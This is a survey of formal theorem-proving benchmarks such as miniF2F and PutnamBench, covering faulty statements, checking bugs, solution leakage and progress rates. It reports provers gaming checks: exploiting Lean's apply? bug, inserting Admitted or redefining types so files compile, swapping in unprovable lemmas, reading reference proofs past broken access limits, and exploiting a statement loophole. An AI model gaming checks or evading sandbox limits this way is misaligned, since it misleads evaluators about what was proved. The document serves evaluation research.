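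Correcting the unprovable statements also leaves the simplified ones in place. Ospanov counted 85 of the 244 test statements, about a third, as simplified to some degree. A team whose prover keeps failing on a false statement has a strong reason to find and fix the error, but a statement that is too easy doesn't cause such failures. Simplified statements therefore probably remained longer in the versions on which systems reached 100%.

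A full score on those versions may therefore overstate performance on the original problems. It is hard to say by how much, because the five provers in the audit were small models with 32 attempts each, and a recent agent would probably do much better on v2c.

### Competing versions of miniF2F

Researchers have copied and repaired miniF2F many times. Besides the original Lean 3 release, there are versions from the Draft, Sketch, and Prove project, the Kimina team, and Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, as well as a Lean 4 port maintained by Kaiyu Yang. Papers often omit which version they used. Harmonic's version also divides the problems differently between training, validation and test sets, so a test score on it covers different problems from a score on the original test set. Someone else has repackaged Harmonic's version with the original split.

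Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on several of these versions. The checks produce warnings for patterns that often cause trouble, such as division by something that might be zero. They also identify proven faults, each with a proof that Lean can check, for example that the theorem has a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses.

| Version | Statements | Warnings and faults | Proven faults |
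|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's Lean 4 port, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| Yang's Lean 4 port, later version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| Kimina team, test half only | 244 | 37 | 1 |
| Harmonic | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| miniF2F-v2s | 488 | 181 | 8 |
| miniF2F-v2c | 488 | 193 | 8 |

Between the two dates, proven faults in Yang's port, the stricter measure, fell from 13 to 6, but warnings rose by more than two-thirds. A version with more warnings is not necessarily worse.

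Nor does a count of zero show that every statement is faithful. One problem defines an operation *a* ∗ *b* = *a*^*b* + *b*^*a* for positive integers and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. Harmonic's version has already substituted the numbers:

`2 ^ 6 + 6 ^ 2 = 100`

This statement is true, so no automatic check for false or contradictory statements would flag it, even though the translator has already done the little reasoning the problem required.

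The results for miniF2F-v2 are harder to interpret. Ospanov's team wrote a formal proof for every problem, which should have ruled out false statements, but the checks found three counterexamples in each of its two versions. The two findings cannot both be true of the same files unless a difference in the Lean version changes what a statement means.

### What the warnings measure

The checks produced 4,833 findings across five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, a set of 325 problems from DeepSeek. Of these findings, 398 were proven faults. The checks did not cover PutnamBench.

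The program looks for missing safeguards. For example, when a statement contains *a* − *b* for natural numbers, the subtraction is safe if *b* ≤ *a*, so the program tries to prove this from the hypotheses using a few of Lean's standard tactics. If it fails, it issues a warning, even though a harder proof may exist.

The 4,833 warnings from 10,318 statements checked do not imply an error rate of 47%. One statement can produce several warnings, and the total counts 13 versions of the five benchmarks separately, so the same miniF2F problem can appear up to seven times. Many warnings are also false alarms. Ammanamanchi's team examined 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 of the statements did have the necessary safeguard, in a form the program had not recognized.

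A real difference between the formal statement and the original problem can be harmless. In the AIME problem with three fractions, allowing a denominator to be zero adds cases to the proof but no solutions, so the formal statement is still true.

Of the 398 proven faults, 199 are axioms in ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a prover could solve a problem by citing an axiom that already contains the conclusion. This is a serious defect in a benchmark, but it is different from mistranslating a problem. The total could also be too low, because the program cannot detect when a translation leaves out the equality case of an inequality, which requires reading the English.

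To see how proven faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 faulty problems from four of the benchmarks and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a Kimina model had solved none of the original statements, which were all unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three and the Kimina model solved two. The sample is small and not random, but as in the miniF2F audit, the repairs made some impossible problems solvable without making them easy.

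### Asking language models to find the faults

Reading thousands of translations takes a lot of expert time. Results so far suggest that language models work better as a first filter for these translations than as a final check.

Ammanamanchi's team asked several models to check each of 92 labeled problems for six types of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. It was much better at detecting missing or extra conditions than translations that changed a problem's logic.

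Ospanov's team found that language models approved bad translations of problems into Lean. The team had a program called Herald translate the miniF2F test problems, with up to 128 attempts at each. A judge based on language models accepted 97.5% of the translations, while human experts accepted 62.7%. For the Kimina team's translator, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

The team then gave the translations to provers, so that a system had to go from English to a finished proof. With the Kimina translator and Goedel-Prover-V2, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. The score fell to 49.2% when people gave no credit for proofs of oversimplified statements. On v2s, the scores were 74.2% and 69.7%. The gap is probably much smaller there because v2s corrected the English texts, some of which had been simplified or incomplete.

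Faulty formal statements also occur outside benchmarks. Asher and colleagues describe a large formalization project on the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in which an AI agent could not prove a lemma and replaced it with a stronger one that was unprovable. A mathematician caught the change during review. People later found three other faulty statements, including one with a hypothesis that nothing could satisfy.

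### Faults in ProofNet and PutnamBench

Olympiad problems are easier to translate than undergraduate mathematics, which uses more definitions from the proof assistant's library. ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, had a reputation for errors by November 2024. That month, Poiroux (2024) estimated that more than a quarter of its translations were inaccurate in *ProofNet fix*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server.

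A later audit, *Ground False*, reports a much higher figure. Of 367 ProofNet statements, 104 (28%) were mathematically false and another 100 were unfaithful but not false, for a total of 204 (56%). No prover could therefore score above about 72% on the full set. Low ProofNet scores on uncorrected statements are weak evidence that undergraduate mathematics is hard for provers.

On six other benchmarks, the same procedure of Lean checks, a language-model judge and human review gave rates of unfaithful statements between 4.8% and 60.0%. *Ground False* attributes most of this variation to how carefully people had prepared each benchmark. The count of false statements is more reliable than the count of unfaithful ones because judging faithfulness is partly subjective, as the distance problem in miniF2F illustrates.

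The best evidence of mismatches in PutnamBench comes from Aleph Prover, which had both the English problem and the Lean statement. It flagged 28 problems where the two did not match and proposed a correction for each. Logical Intelligence checked each proposal by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28. Fifteen of these came from the second run. In the first run, the company had left out every problem whose statement Aleph had changed.

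The 28 problems are 4.2% of the benchmark. If all of them had been unprovable, the highest possible score before correction would have been 644 of 672, or 95.8%, but some may have been provable and merely different from the exam question. There are probably more than 28 faulty statements, because a Lean statement is more likely to be checked against the English when proof attempts fail than when it is easy to prove. These errors remained even though PutnamBench's translators had a second person check every statement.

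A system that corrects the statements it is meant to prove could also make them easier, so the maintainers' review is an important safeguard.

Reading a prover's proofs can reveal formal statements that are too weak, as well as ones that are false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the prover Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was surprisingly easy because the formal statement was weaker than Erdős intended.

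Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, argue that benchmark creators should find such errors before release by writing a formal proof of every problem. They point out that the Kimina team was still finding unprovable miniF2F statements in April 2025, almost four years after the benchmark's release. PutnamBench was released without proofs, and its creators ask users not to publish theirs, to keep them out of training data.

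A complete set of proofs would have exposed the false statements but not the weak or contradictory ones, which also have proofs, often suspiciously short ones. Writing the proofs also takes a lot of work. The formal proof of one miniF2F problem, IMO 1985 Problem 6, is more than 1,200 lines long.

### When the statement contains the answer

A statement can be true, and correct in every detail, and still ask less of a prover than the exam asked of a contestant, because it includes the answer. Problem B4 of the 2007 Putnam exam asks for the number of pairs of real polynomials *P* and *Q* such that *P*² + *Q*² = *X*^(2*n*) + 1 and *P* has the higher degree. The answer is 2^(*n*+1). PutnamBench keeps answers like this in a definition of their own:

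```
abbrev putnam_2007_b4_solution : ℕ → ℕ := sorry
-- fun n ↦ 2 ^ (n + 1)
```

The theorem to prove is then that the number of pairs equals `putnam_2007_b4_solution n`. In the answer-given setting, which Tsoukalas and colleagues used for their first tests, the formula in the comment replaces `sorry`. In the hidden-answer setting, the prover has to supply the formula.

When a formal statement hides the answer, a prover could supply one that is correct but that a human grader would reject. For example, it could define the solution as "the number of pairs of polynomials that satisfy these conditions", which turns the theorem into a statement that a number equals itself. Lean would accept the proof because its kernel can check only that the answer is correct. Multiple-choice questions in miniF2F-v2c avoid this problem because the options are fixed.

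In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the hidden answers matter. They counted 340 answer problems among the 660 then in PutnamBench. Their system first has gpt-oss-120b solve the problem in ordinary language, check its reasoning and correct any errors, for up to 30 rounds. The model then writes its answer into the Lean definition, and Goedel-Prover-V2 makes 32 attempts at the proof.

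| Method | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answers given | 43 |
| Answers found first, with self-checking | 36 |
| Answers found first, without self-checking | 32 |
| Prover has to fill in both the answer and the proof | 23 |
| Language model solves the problem and rewrites the Lean statement in one step | 19 |

The system's score fell only from 43 to 36 when it had to find the answers itself. Of the 36 problems it solved, 19 required an answer and 17 required only a proof. The formal prover did much worse when it had to find the answers itself. If it solved most of those 17 proof-only problems, it solved only a handful that required an answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that such provers had never trained on statements that left both the answer and the proof to be filled in.

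The combined system had more difficulty proving the answers than finding them. gpt-oss-120b got 293 of the 340 right (86%), or 265 without the self-checking, but Goedel-Prover-V2 could prove very few of them. A much better prover would have benefited more from having the answers. If it could prove everything, it would have failed only on the 47 problems with wrong answers, which make up 7% of the benchmark. That share should shrink as general-purpose models improve.

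The team also rewrote the test half of miniF2F to hide the answers and corrected about 15 statements, eight of which had not required the maximum or minimum to be reached. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 215 of the original problems. On the new version, it solved 57 when it had to fill in the answers itself, and the combined system solved 201, or 204 without self-checking. gpt-oss-120b had found every answer, so missing answers cannot explain the combined system's lower score. The stricter statements are a more likely cause.

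In both of the weaker methods, models sometimes gave circular answers by copying the problem's conditions into the definition of the solution, and Liu's team had to check the proofs by hand to exclude these cases. Their own system largely avoids this problem because the prover receives a statement with the answer already filled in and cannot change it.

A later system, Midas Prover, has reportedly reached a full score on PutnamBench with the answers hidden. To check such a result, someone has to read the hundreds of definitions the system filled in, as well as run the proofs through Lean.

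## Faulty checking, leaked solutions and tests on new exams

Even with faithful statements, a full score would be misleading if the checking program accepted invalid proofs or the models had already seen the solutions. Both have happened in tests of formal provers, but neither seems to explain much of the full scores on PutnamBench.

### How an incomplete proof can pass

Lean's kernel checks only the proofs that reach it. Before that, Lean's front end reads the file, runs the tactics and builds the proof. An evaluation program that just compiles the file and looks for error messages relies on the front end to report every problem.

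A file can compile without proving the intended theorem in several ways:

- It leaves a gap, and the evaluation program misses Lean's warning about `sorry`.
- It adds an axiom that states the conclusion, then cites the axiom.
- It changes the meaning of a term in the statement. Lwin gives the example of `IsGreatest`, mathlib's term for the largest element of a set. If a file redefines it to mean any element of the set, the theorem looks the same, but the prover no longer has to show that nothing in the set is larger.
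- It redefines the `theorem` command itself, so that Lean reads the proof and does nothing with it.

General-purpose models can produce files that compile without proving the theorem. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier run of Claude Opus 4.6 on a Rocq version of miniF2F, with only the compiler as a tool. The model correctly proved 198 of the 244 test problems. Another 20 files compiled but were invalid: 14 used `Admitted`, Rocq's counterpart of `sorry`, and six redefined a type to avoid proving the original theorem. Counting every file that compiled would have raised the score from 81% to 89%.

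### The `apply?` bug

On 30 April 2025 DeepSeek announced that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 49 PutnamBench problems. The next day, in a Lean chat thread about the prover, Wang Jingting pointed out that both Putnam proofs in the appendix of the paper by Ren and colleagues used the command `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance.

`apply?` helps people write proofs by searching the library for theorems that might help and listing them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can carry on. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete, but in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, the warning sometimes did not appear.

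Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause, and the discussion there produced a very short example:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

`False` is a proposition with no proof, so Lean should have rejected this file. Instead, the following happened:

1. `apply?` failed to finish the goal and inserted a `sorry` without reporting an error.
2. The middle line caused a separate error about universe levels, which Lean uses to rank types and avoid paradoxes.
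3. Lean hides error messages that contain this kind of `sorry`, on the assumption that the user has already seen an error about it. It therefore hid the universe error too.
4. The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem, before the step that warns about `sorry` and sends the proof to the kernel.

The file compiled without errors, but Lean had never added the theorem. A later line that cited `f` would have failed because the name did not exist. The fault was therefore in the front end, and the kernel had not accepted anything false. In DeepSeek's Putnam proofs, `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the sizes of sets into natural numbers, had the same effect as the middle line.

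Zhu came to think the model had discovered the trick during training. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts. A researcher who had worked on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 said in the chat thread that V1.5's checker relied on Lean's warning messages, and that V2's probably did too.

The effect on the published scores was small. Participants in the thread identified three false proofs. Two were for PutnamBench problems (2005 A4 and 2007 B4) and came from the 7-billion-parameter model. The third was for a problem in the validation half of miniF2F, and no other miniF2F proof that DeepSeek had released used `apply?`. The miniF2F test score therefore stayed at 217 of 244, or 88.9%, while the validation score fell from 222 to 221.

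The effect on PutnamBench is less clear. The January 2026 leaderboard, as reproduced by Requena and colleagues, lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 47 solved problems instead of 49. The bug may not be the reason, since the two known false Putnam proofs came from the smaller model and the 49 solutions came from the larger one. The smaller model's total of 23 is more doubtful. Rute (2025) noted in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that this model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, according to DeepSeek's paper.

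An update had already removed this form of the bug by Lean 4.13.0. Zhu then found a related form that still worked, and the developers fixed it within days, for version 4.20.0.

### Stricter checks

The simplest remedy is to list the axioms behind each proof with Lean's `#print axioms` command. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, and a hidden `sorry` normally appears as an additional one. For DeepSeek's false proofs, the command would have reported that the theorem did not exist.

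However, while investigating the DeepSeek proofs, Zhu found that in Lean 4.19.0 the command could wrongly report that a theorem containing `sorry` depended on no axioms. Lean did print an error in that case, so an evaluator who checked both the error messages and the axioms would have caught the problem.

A stronger method is to compare the finished file with a trusted copy of the problem. Rob Lewis's program for grading students' Lean homework was the first tool to catch the `apply?` bug this way. It reported that the submission did not contain the required theorem.

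Lean's developers have since released a tool called comparator for the same purpose. In the setup that Lwin describes, one file contains the trusted statement and another contains the candidate proof, which Lean compiles in a restricted environment. Comparator checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files, so it would catch a redefined `IsGreatest`. It also checks the axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that comparator does not deal with the `apply?` bug. This is surprising, because a comparison with a trusted copy should reveal that the theorem is missing, as it did with Lewis's program.

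Even a perfect comparison can't protect against a bug in the kernel, so comparator can also send the proof to nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean. A false proof would then have to pass both programs. Lwin used this check on Forall's software-verification proofs. In one set of runs, it accepted all 69 proofs it could judge. In other runs, it rejected some proofs, but only because they relied on axioms already in the software projects. The automatic checks on Forall's PutnamBench proofs included a statement comparison and an axiom check, but not a second kernel.

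Two of the earlier provers also did well in an outside audit. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, checked 635 published miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover and found no `sorry` in any of them. All 438 DeepSeek proofs used only the standard axioms. DeepSeek's original release had 439 proofs, so the audit probably did not include the false proof.

Of Kimina-Prover's 197 test proofs, 186 met the same standard. The other 11 used `native_decide`, a tactic that compiles a calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the result. Such a proof depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`. The 11 proofs may still be correct, but without them Kimina-Prover's score would fall from 80.7% to 76.2%.

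Yang and colleagues could not audit Goedel-Prover-V2 because the files its developers released as miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` still in place of the proofs.

Faulty checking probably does not explain the full PutnamBench scores. The known bug affected very few proofs and is fixed in current versions of Lean. Several groups have reached 672 with different programs, and Tsoukalas asks developers for their proofs so he can verify them before adding a system to the leaderboard.

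### Solutions in the training data or on the network

A solution may leak to a model through its training data or during the test. Leaks during the test became a practical problem once provers were agents that could search files and run commands.

Lwin found several such leaks in early runs, apparently on software-verification tasks whose reference proofs are public. Some agents read the folder containing the reference proofs, because a setting meant to block access had no effect when the agent ran without permission checks. Others found a second copy elsewhere on the computer or downloaded the material from the internet. Their proofs were almost identical to the references, with similarity scores of 0.99 to 1.00.

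Forall now uses the operating system to limit which files the agent and any program it starts can open. Network traffic can go only to the company that runs the model, and a log records every refused request. The library search tool returns theorem statements without their proofs. For PutnamBench, the workspace also leaves out the benchmark's own files, which include reference solutions.

These restrictions were probably necessary. When Lwin ran another system, Numina-Lean-Agent, on the software tasks, it tried to reach public code-hosting sites 425 times, across 26 of the 86 tasks with an audit log. The network control blocked every request, so nobody knows whether any would have found a reference proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a simpler precaution, turning off all internet access for a test on 32 randomly chosen Putnam problems.

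Lwin acknowledges that none of this affects what a model learned in training. PutnamBench's creators hoped to limit that kind of leakage by keeping formal proofs private. But informal solutions to past Putnam exams have been in books and online for years. Current models have very likely trained on many of them, and a model that has memorized an informal solution only needs to translate it into Lean.

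Translating an informal proof into a formal one can still be harder than finding the informal proof. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 olympiad-style problems in two sets. With 128 attempts at a complete proof, the model solved 20.0% of the basic set and 3.3% of the advanced set. Including a correct informal proof in the prompt did not change either score.

Informal solutions probably help agents more, because agents can keep correcting their Lean code. Goedel-Architect, for example, solved its last two miniF2F problems only after it received informal proofs. Remembered solutions could therefore have raised scores on old Putnam problems. The best way to find out is to test provers on new problems.

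### The Putnam exam of December 2025

The Putnam exam of 6 December 2025 provided twelve new problems. The top human score was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2. The company Axiom received the problems from an official proctor as each session began and gave them to its prover, AxiomProver. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the system had proved eight of the problems in Lean by the end of the exam. It proved the other four over the following days.

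Other groups reported results over the next six months:

| System | Problems solved | Reported time in minutes | Time for Problem A5 in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 8 during the exam, 12 in total | 2,682 | 518 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | 2,160 | Not solved |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 3,889 | 2,040 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Rocq | 10 | 1,062 | Not solved |
| LEAP | 12 | 822 | 122 |
| MerLean-Prover | 12 | 789 | 235 |

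The figures for Seed-Prover 1.5 come from a comparison in *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026), and the time reported for Seed-Prover 1.5 covers only the 11 problems it solved.

Problem A5 was the hardest for most of the systems. It asks which patterns of ups and downs fit the most arrangements of the numbers 1 to *n*. For *n* = 3, "up, up" fits only 1, 2, 3, while "up, down" fits 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. In general, the patterns that alternate between up and down fit the most arrangements. Axiom's staff could sketch the argument in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver's formal proof is 2,054 lines long.

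The times are not a fair measure of speed. The second session of the exam lasted 180 minutes, yet Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 270 minutes for B1 and 354 for B5, and counts both as solved by the end of the exam. These figures probably add up the time the system spent on work done in parallel. The time for Claude Opus 4.6 also covers parallel work on several problems, but counts each minute only once.

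It is also unclear how much people contributed to some of the results. Numina-Lean-Agent combines Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. Its developers announced its full score in January 2026 in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026). In the discussion that followed, Joseph Myers asked whether the team had fixed the system's settings before the exam or adjusted them after seeing its attempts. He argued that repeated adjustment would make the result closer to a collaboration between people and AI.

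Liu replied that the team had calculated each problem's budget only after the proof was finished, and that the agent had decided by itself to split off part of A5. This rules out some kinds of human help, but does not show that the system was the same before and after the exam.

LEAP and MerLean-Prover, which use general-purpose models without extra training, came later still. LEAP ran Gemini 3.1 Pro up to twice on each problem. It stores every lemma in a shared graph, so a lemma proved for one plan can be used in another. A separate model call rejects plans that do not make the problem easier. Without this check, LEAP failed on A5 in all eight attempts. In one of them, it expanded a definition, reversed the expansion and ended with a subgoal identical to the original statement.

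MerLean-Prover uses Claude Opus 4.7 and assigns planning, writing Lean and checking to separate agents. Other groups had published solutions to the exam by the time of these two tests, so the results are weaker evidence about leakage. They are still good evidence that proving the problems had become faster.

The Rocq experiment is the best control for leakage. Claude Opus 4.6's training cutoff was May 2025, seven months before the exam, and Baudart's team ran it on a computer without internet access. Much less training material exists for Rocq than for Lean. People intervened only to resume the run after crashes and pauses. The model solved ten problems, using 1.9 billion tokens at an estimated cost of $1,760.

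One of the ten, Problem A3, needed a second attempt. The problem describes a game in which a player who cannot move loses, but the first Rocq version allowed a strategy of never moving. The model used this loophole to "prove" that the second player wins. It found a genuine proof after the team pointed it to a better formal statement, so its score without that help was nine.

### How much twelve problems can show

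A score on twelve problems is imprecise. A system that solves 78% of such problems would have about a 5% chance of solving all twelve. AxiomProver solved eight during the exam, which is consistent with a long-run success rate of anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The difference between scores of 11 and 12 therefore means very little. Teams with poor results also have less reason to publish them.

Results can also vary between tests of the same system. The comparison by Li and colleagues lists Harmonic's Aristotle as solving ten problems, all except A5 and B4. When Kung and colleagues ran it twice on each problem, it solved nine, including B4 but not A5, B5 or B6.

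Twelve problems are still enough to detect a very large effect. A prover that could solve only a fifth of unseen problems would solve eight or more out of twelve less than once in a thousand exams. The most direct comparison is for Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 88% of PutnamBench and 11 of the 12 new problems (92%). Its benchmark score therefore does not seem to depend much on remembered solutions.

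By January 2026, Aleph Prover had solved 668 problems, all but four of the benchmark. The benchmark already included the new exam, so Aleph Prover must have solved at least eight of the exam's twelve problems.

Hilbert had solved 55.9% of PutnamBench with one run per problem, but Kung and colleagues found that it solved only 4 of the 12 problems on the new exam, even with a newer Gemini model and two runs of up to seven days each. A system with a true success rate of 55.9% would solve four or fewer about one time in ten, so the drop could be due to chance, an unusually hard exam or leaked solutions to some of the older problems.

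A better test would use systems frozen before the exam. In May 2025 Myers also suggested giving every system the same independently written Lean statements. The December 2026 exam is the next opportunity, but no results from formal provers had appeared by 5 December 2026.

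## How fast formal provers caught up with informal models

The best PutnamBench score rose from 10% to 90% in about seven months of 2025. On miniF2F, the rise from 30% to 90% took nearly four years. Informal models, which write answers or proofs in ordinary mathematical language, had reached similar scores on comparable problems roughly six to ten months earlier. By the end of 2025, the gap had probably shrunk to a month or two.

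### The best scores by date

Percentages make progress near 0% and 100% look smaller than it is. A common alternative is to convert each score *p* to its log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 10% has −2.20 and 90% has 2.20. Going from 1% to 10% raises the log-odds as much as going from 90% to 99%. A score of 100% has no finite log-odds.

The table lists record scores on the Lean versions by publication date, with log-odds in brackets. It leaves out a few records that lasted only weeks.

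| Date | System | miniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | GPT-f | 29.2% (−0.89) | |
| February 2022 | GPT-f with expert iteration | 36.6% (−0.55) | |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% (−0.36) | |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover | 50.0% (0.00) | |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | | 1 of 640 (−6.46) |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% (0.55) | |
| October 2024 | InternLM2.5-StepProver | 65.9% (0.66) | 6 of 640 (−4.66) |
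| February 2025 | BFS-Prover | 73.0% (0.99) | |
| February 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover | | 8 of 644 (−4.38) |
| 30 April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% (2.08) | 47 of 657 (−2.56) |
| Late July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% (5.49) | 331 of 657 (0.02) |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | | 462 of 660 (0.85) |
| 30 November 2025 | Aleph Prover | | 500 of 660 (1.14) |
| Mid-December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | | 580 of 660 (1.98) |
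| 22 December 2025 | Aleph Prover | | 637 of 672 (2.90) |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph Prover | | 668 of 672 (5.12) |
| June 2026 | Goedel-Architect | 100% | |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph Prover | | 672 of 672 |

The PutnamBench record rose from 10% to 90% in an estimated seven months, from mid-May to about 18 December 2025. These dates are interpolated because no published score is exactly 10% or 90%, and they assume that log-odds rise linearly between one record and the next. Log-odds rose by 2.58 in the 92 days between DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover. The first 0.36 of that rise, from −2.56 to −2.20 (the log-odds of 10%), would have taken about 13 days. Without interpolation, the published scores show only that the rise from 10% to 90% took between four and a half and eight months.

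The record score on miniF2F took about 44 months to rise from 30% to 90%, from about September 2021 to about May 2025. PutnamBench scores rose about nine times as fast, measured in log-odds per month.

Most irregularities in the data hardly affect these dates. The changing number of PutnamBench problems moves a score by a point or two at most. The leaderboard of January 2026, as Requena and colleagues reproduce it, lists Seed-Prover at 329 solved problems instead of 331, and Seed-Prover 1.5 at one more than its paper reports. Corrected statements matter more for the highest scores. Even without the 15 problems that Aleph Prover corrected in its second run, though, its score on 22 December was 622 of 672, or 92.6%.

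The miniF2F dates are less certain because teams used different versions of the statements. Harmonic's *One month in* reports 90% for Aristotle, apparently in mid-2024, when the best score in the table was about 50%. Counting that score would mean miniF2F passed 90% almost a year earlier, but Harmonic used its own statements and test split, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

### Informal results on similar problems

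The MATH dataset supplies 130 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, so it is the natural benchmark for comparing informal models with formal provers. In June 2024, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reported that its model answered 75.7% of MATH correctly, about the same as GPT-4o, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 67.7%. By the end of that year the best score was 94.8%, according to Barnett's (2021) forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. Formal provers passed 76% on miniF2F between February and April 2025 and 95% in July.

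This probably overstates the lag, because miniF2F also contains olympiad problems that are much harder than anything in MATH. By April 2025, at most about four months after the 94.8% result, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved 128 of the 130 miniF2F problems that come from MATH. However, it made many attempts at each problem, and these 130 problems cover only algebra and number theory.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer comparison, on PutnamBench itself. For this collection, 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. The collection includes 114 PutnamBench problems in English. The team added the final answer to each problem that had one, to match the setting in which formal provers usually work.

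Gemini 2.5 Pro informally proved almost 83% of these problems, while Goedel-Prover-V2, the best formal model in the comparison, scored below 19%. Varambally and colleagues cited the 83% as the target for Hilbert and compared it with the 13% that the best public provers scored on the whole benchmark. The formal record passed 83% in the first half of December 2025, about six months after the informal result appeared.

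The 83% figure comes from a sample of 114 problems, so its margin of error is about seven points either way. This barely changes the estimated lag, because the formal record passed through the range from 76% to 90% in less than three weeks. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the grading began, so the true lag may be a few months longer.

Shao, Luo and colleagues reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* in November 2025 that their informal model had scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam. It solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and made minor errors on the other. The highest human score was 90. Formal provers passed 98% on PutnamBench around the end of December.

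| Score | Informal models | Formal provers | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | MATH, June 2024 | miniF2F, February to April 2025 | 8 to 10 months |
| 95% | MATH, December 2024 or earlier | miniF2F, July 2025 | 7 months or more |
| 83% | 114 PutnamBench problems, June 2025 | PutnamBench, December 2025 | 6 months |
| 98% | 2024 Putnam exam, November 2025 | PutnamBench, end of December 2025 | 1 to 2 months |

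The 83% row is the most reliable, since both sides worked on the same kind of problem and had to produce proofs. If Harmonic's early score of 90% counted, the lag in the first row would almost disappear, but the second row would not change. The last row compares a 12-problem exam with a 672-problem benchmark, and informal models may have reached that level earlier without anyone publishing it. Still, the row fits with results on the new December 2025 exam, where a formal prover solved all 12 problems within days.

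Informal models may have memorized old Putnam solutions, which would make formal provers' lag look longer than it was. Dekoninck's team could not rule out contamination but found that it mattered less than the difficulty of the problems. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) describes tests on 96 newly released Putnam-level problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well on these too, so memorization is unlikely to be the main explanation, but the models did worse on problems from the actual 2024 exam.

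Formal provers lagged informal models in some areas, but on olympiad proofs a formal system led for about a year, using an amount of computing that few other groups could afford. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six IMO problems in July 2024, when informal models were still poor at olympiad proofs. A year later, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* still judged that language models had some way to go to match AlphaProof's proofs. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) recounts that an AI system then reached an official gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO. In the same month, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems with formal proofs.

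### Right answers and valid proofs

One objection to the MATH comparison is that MATH scores count only final answers. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, while a formal prover gets no credit unless every step is correct. Shao and colleagues add that models trained only to get the right answer often write invalid proofs and then fail to detect the errors.

Dekoninck and colleagues measured the difference on recent competition problems by having the judges grade the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. Requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had similar scores for answers alone. The drop on MATH would probably be smaller because its problems are easier, but part of the apparent lag on MATH still comes from grading only the final answers. The comparison is also biased in the other direction,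 because miniF2F usually gives provers the answer and MATH does not.

The graded Putnam proofs largely resolve the objection, because people marked complete arguments in both cases and informal models were still far ahead in mid-2025. Grading error is too small to explain the gap. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them, which implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If judges are equally likely to reject a correct proof as to accept an incorrect one, an observed score of 83% corresponds to a true score of (0.83 − 0.05)/0.90, or about 87%.

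A graded proof is still less useful than a formally checked one, because the user has to find a competent grader. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the collection included a statement that the model had failed to solve the problem. Someone with 100 of Gemini's Putnam proofs would have no easy way to tell which 17 were wrong, whereas a formal prover's failures are obvious.

DeepSeekMath-V2 tries to supply this missing check in ordinary language. Shao's team trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and score it 1, 0.5 or 0, in line with mathematicians' scores. The verifier could earn full reward by guessing the score and inventing faults to justify it, so another model checks that the faults exist. The proof-writing model is rewarded both for the quality of its proof and for assessing it honestly, so it gets a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding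 it.

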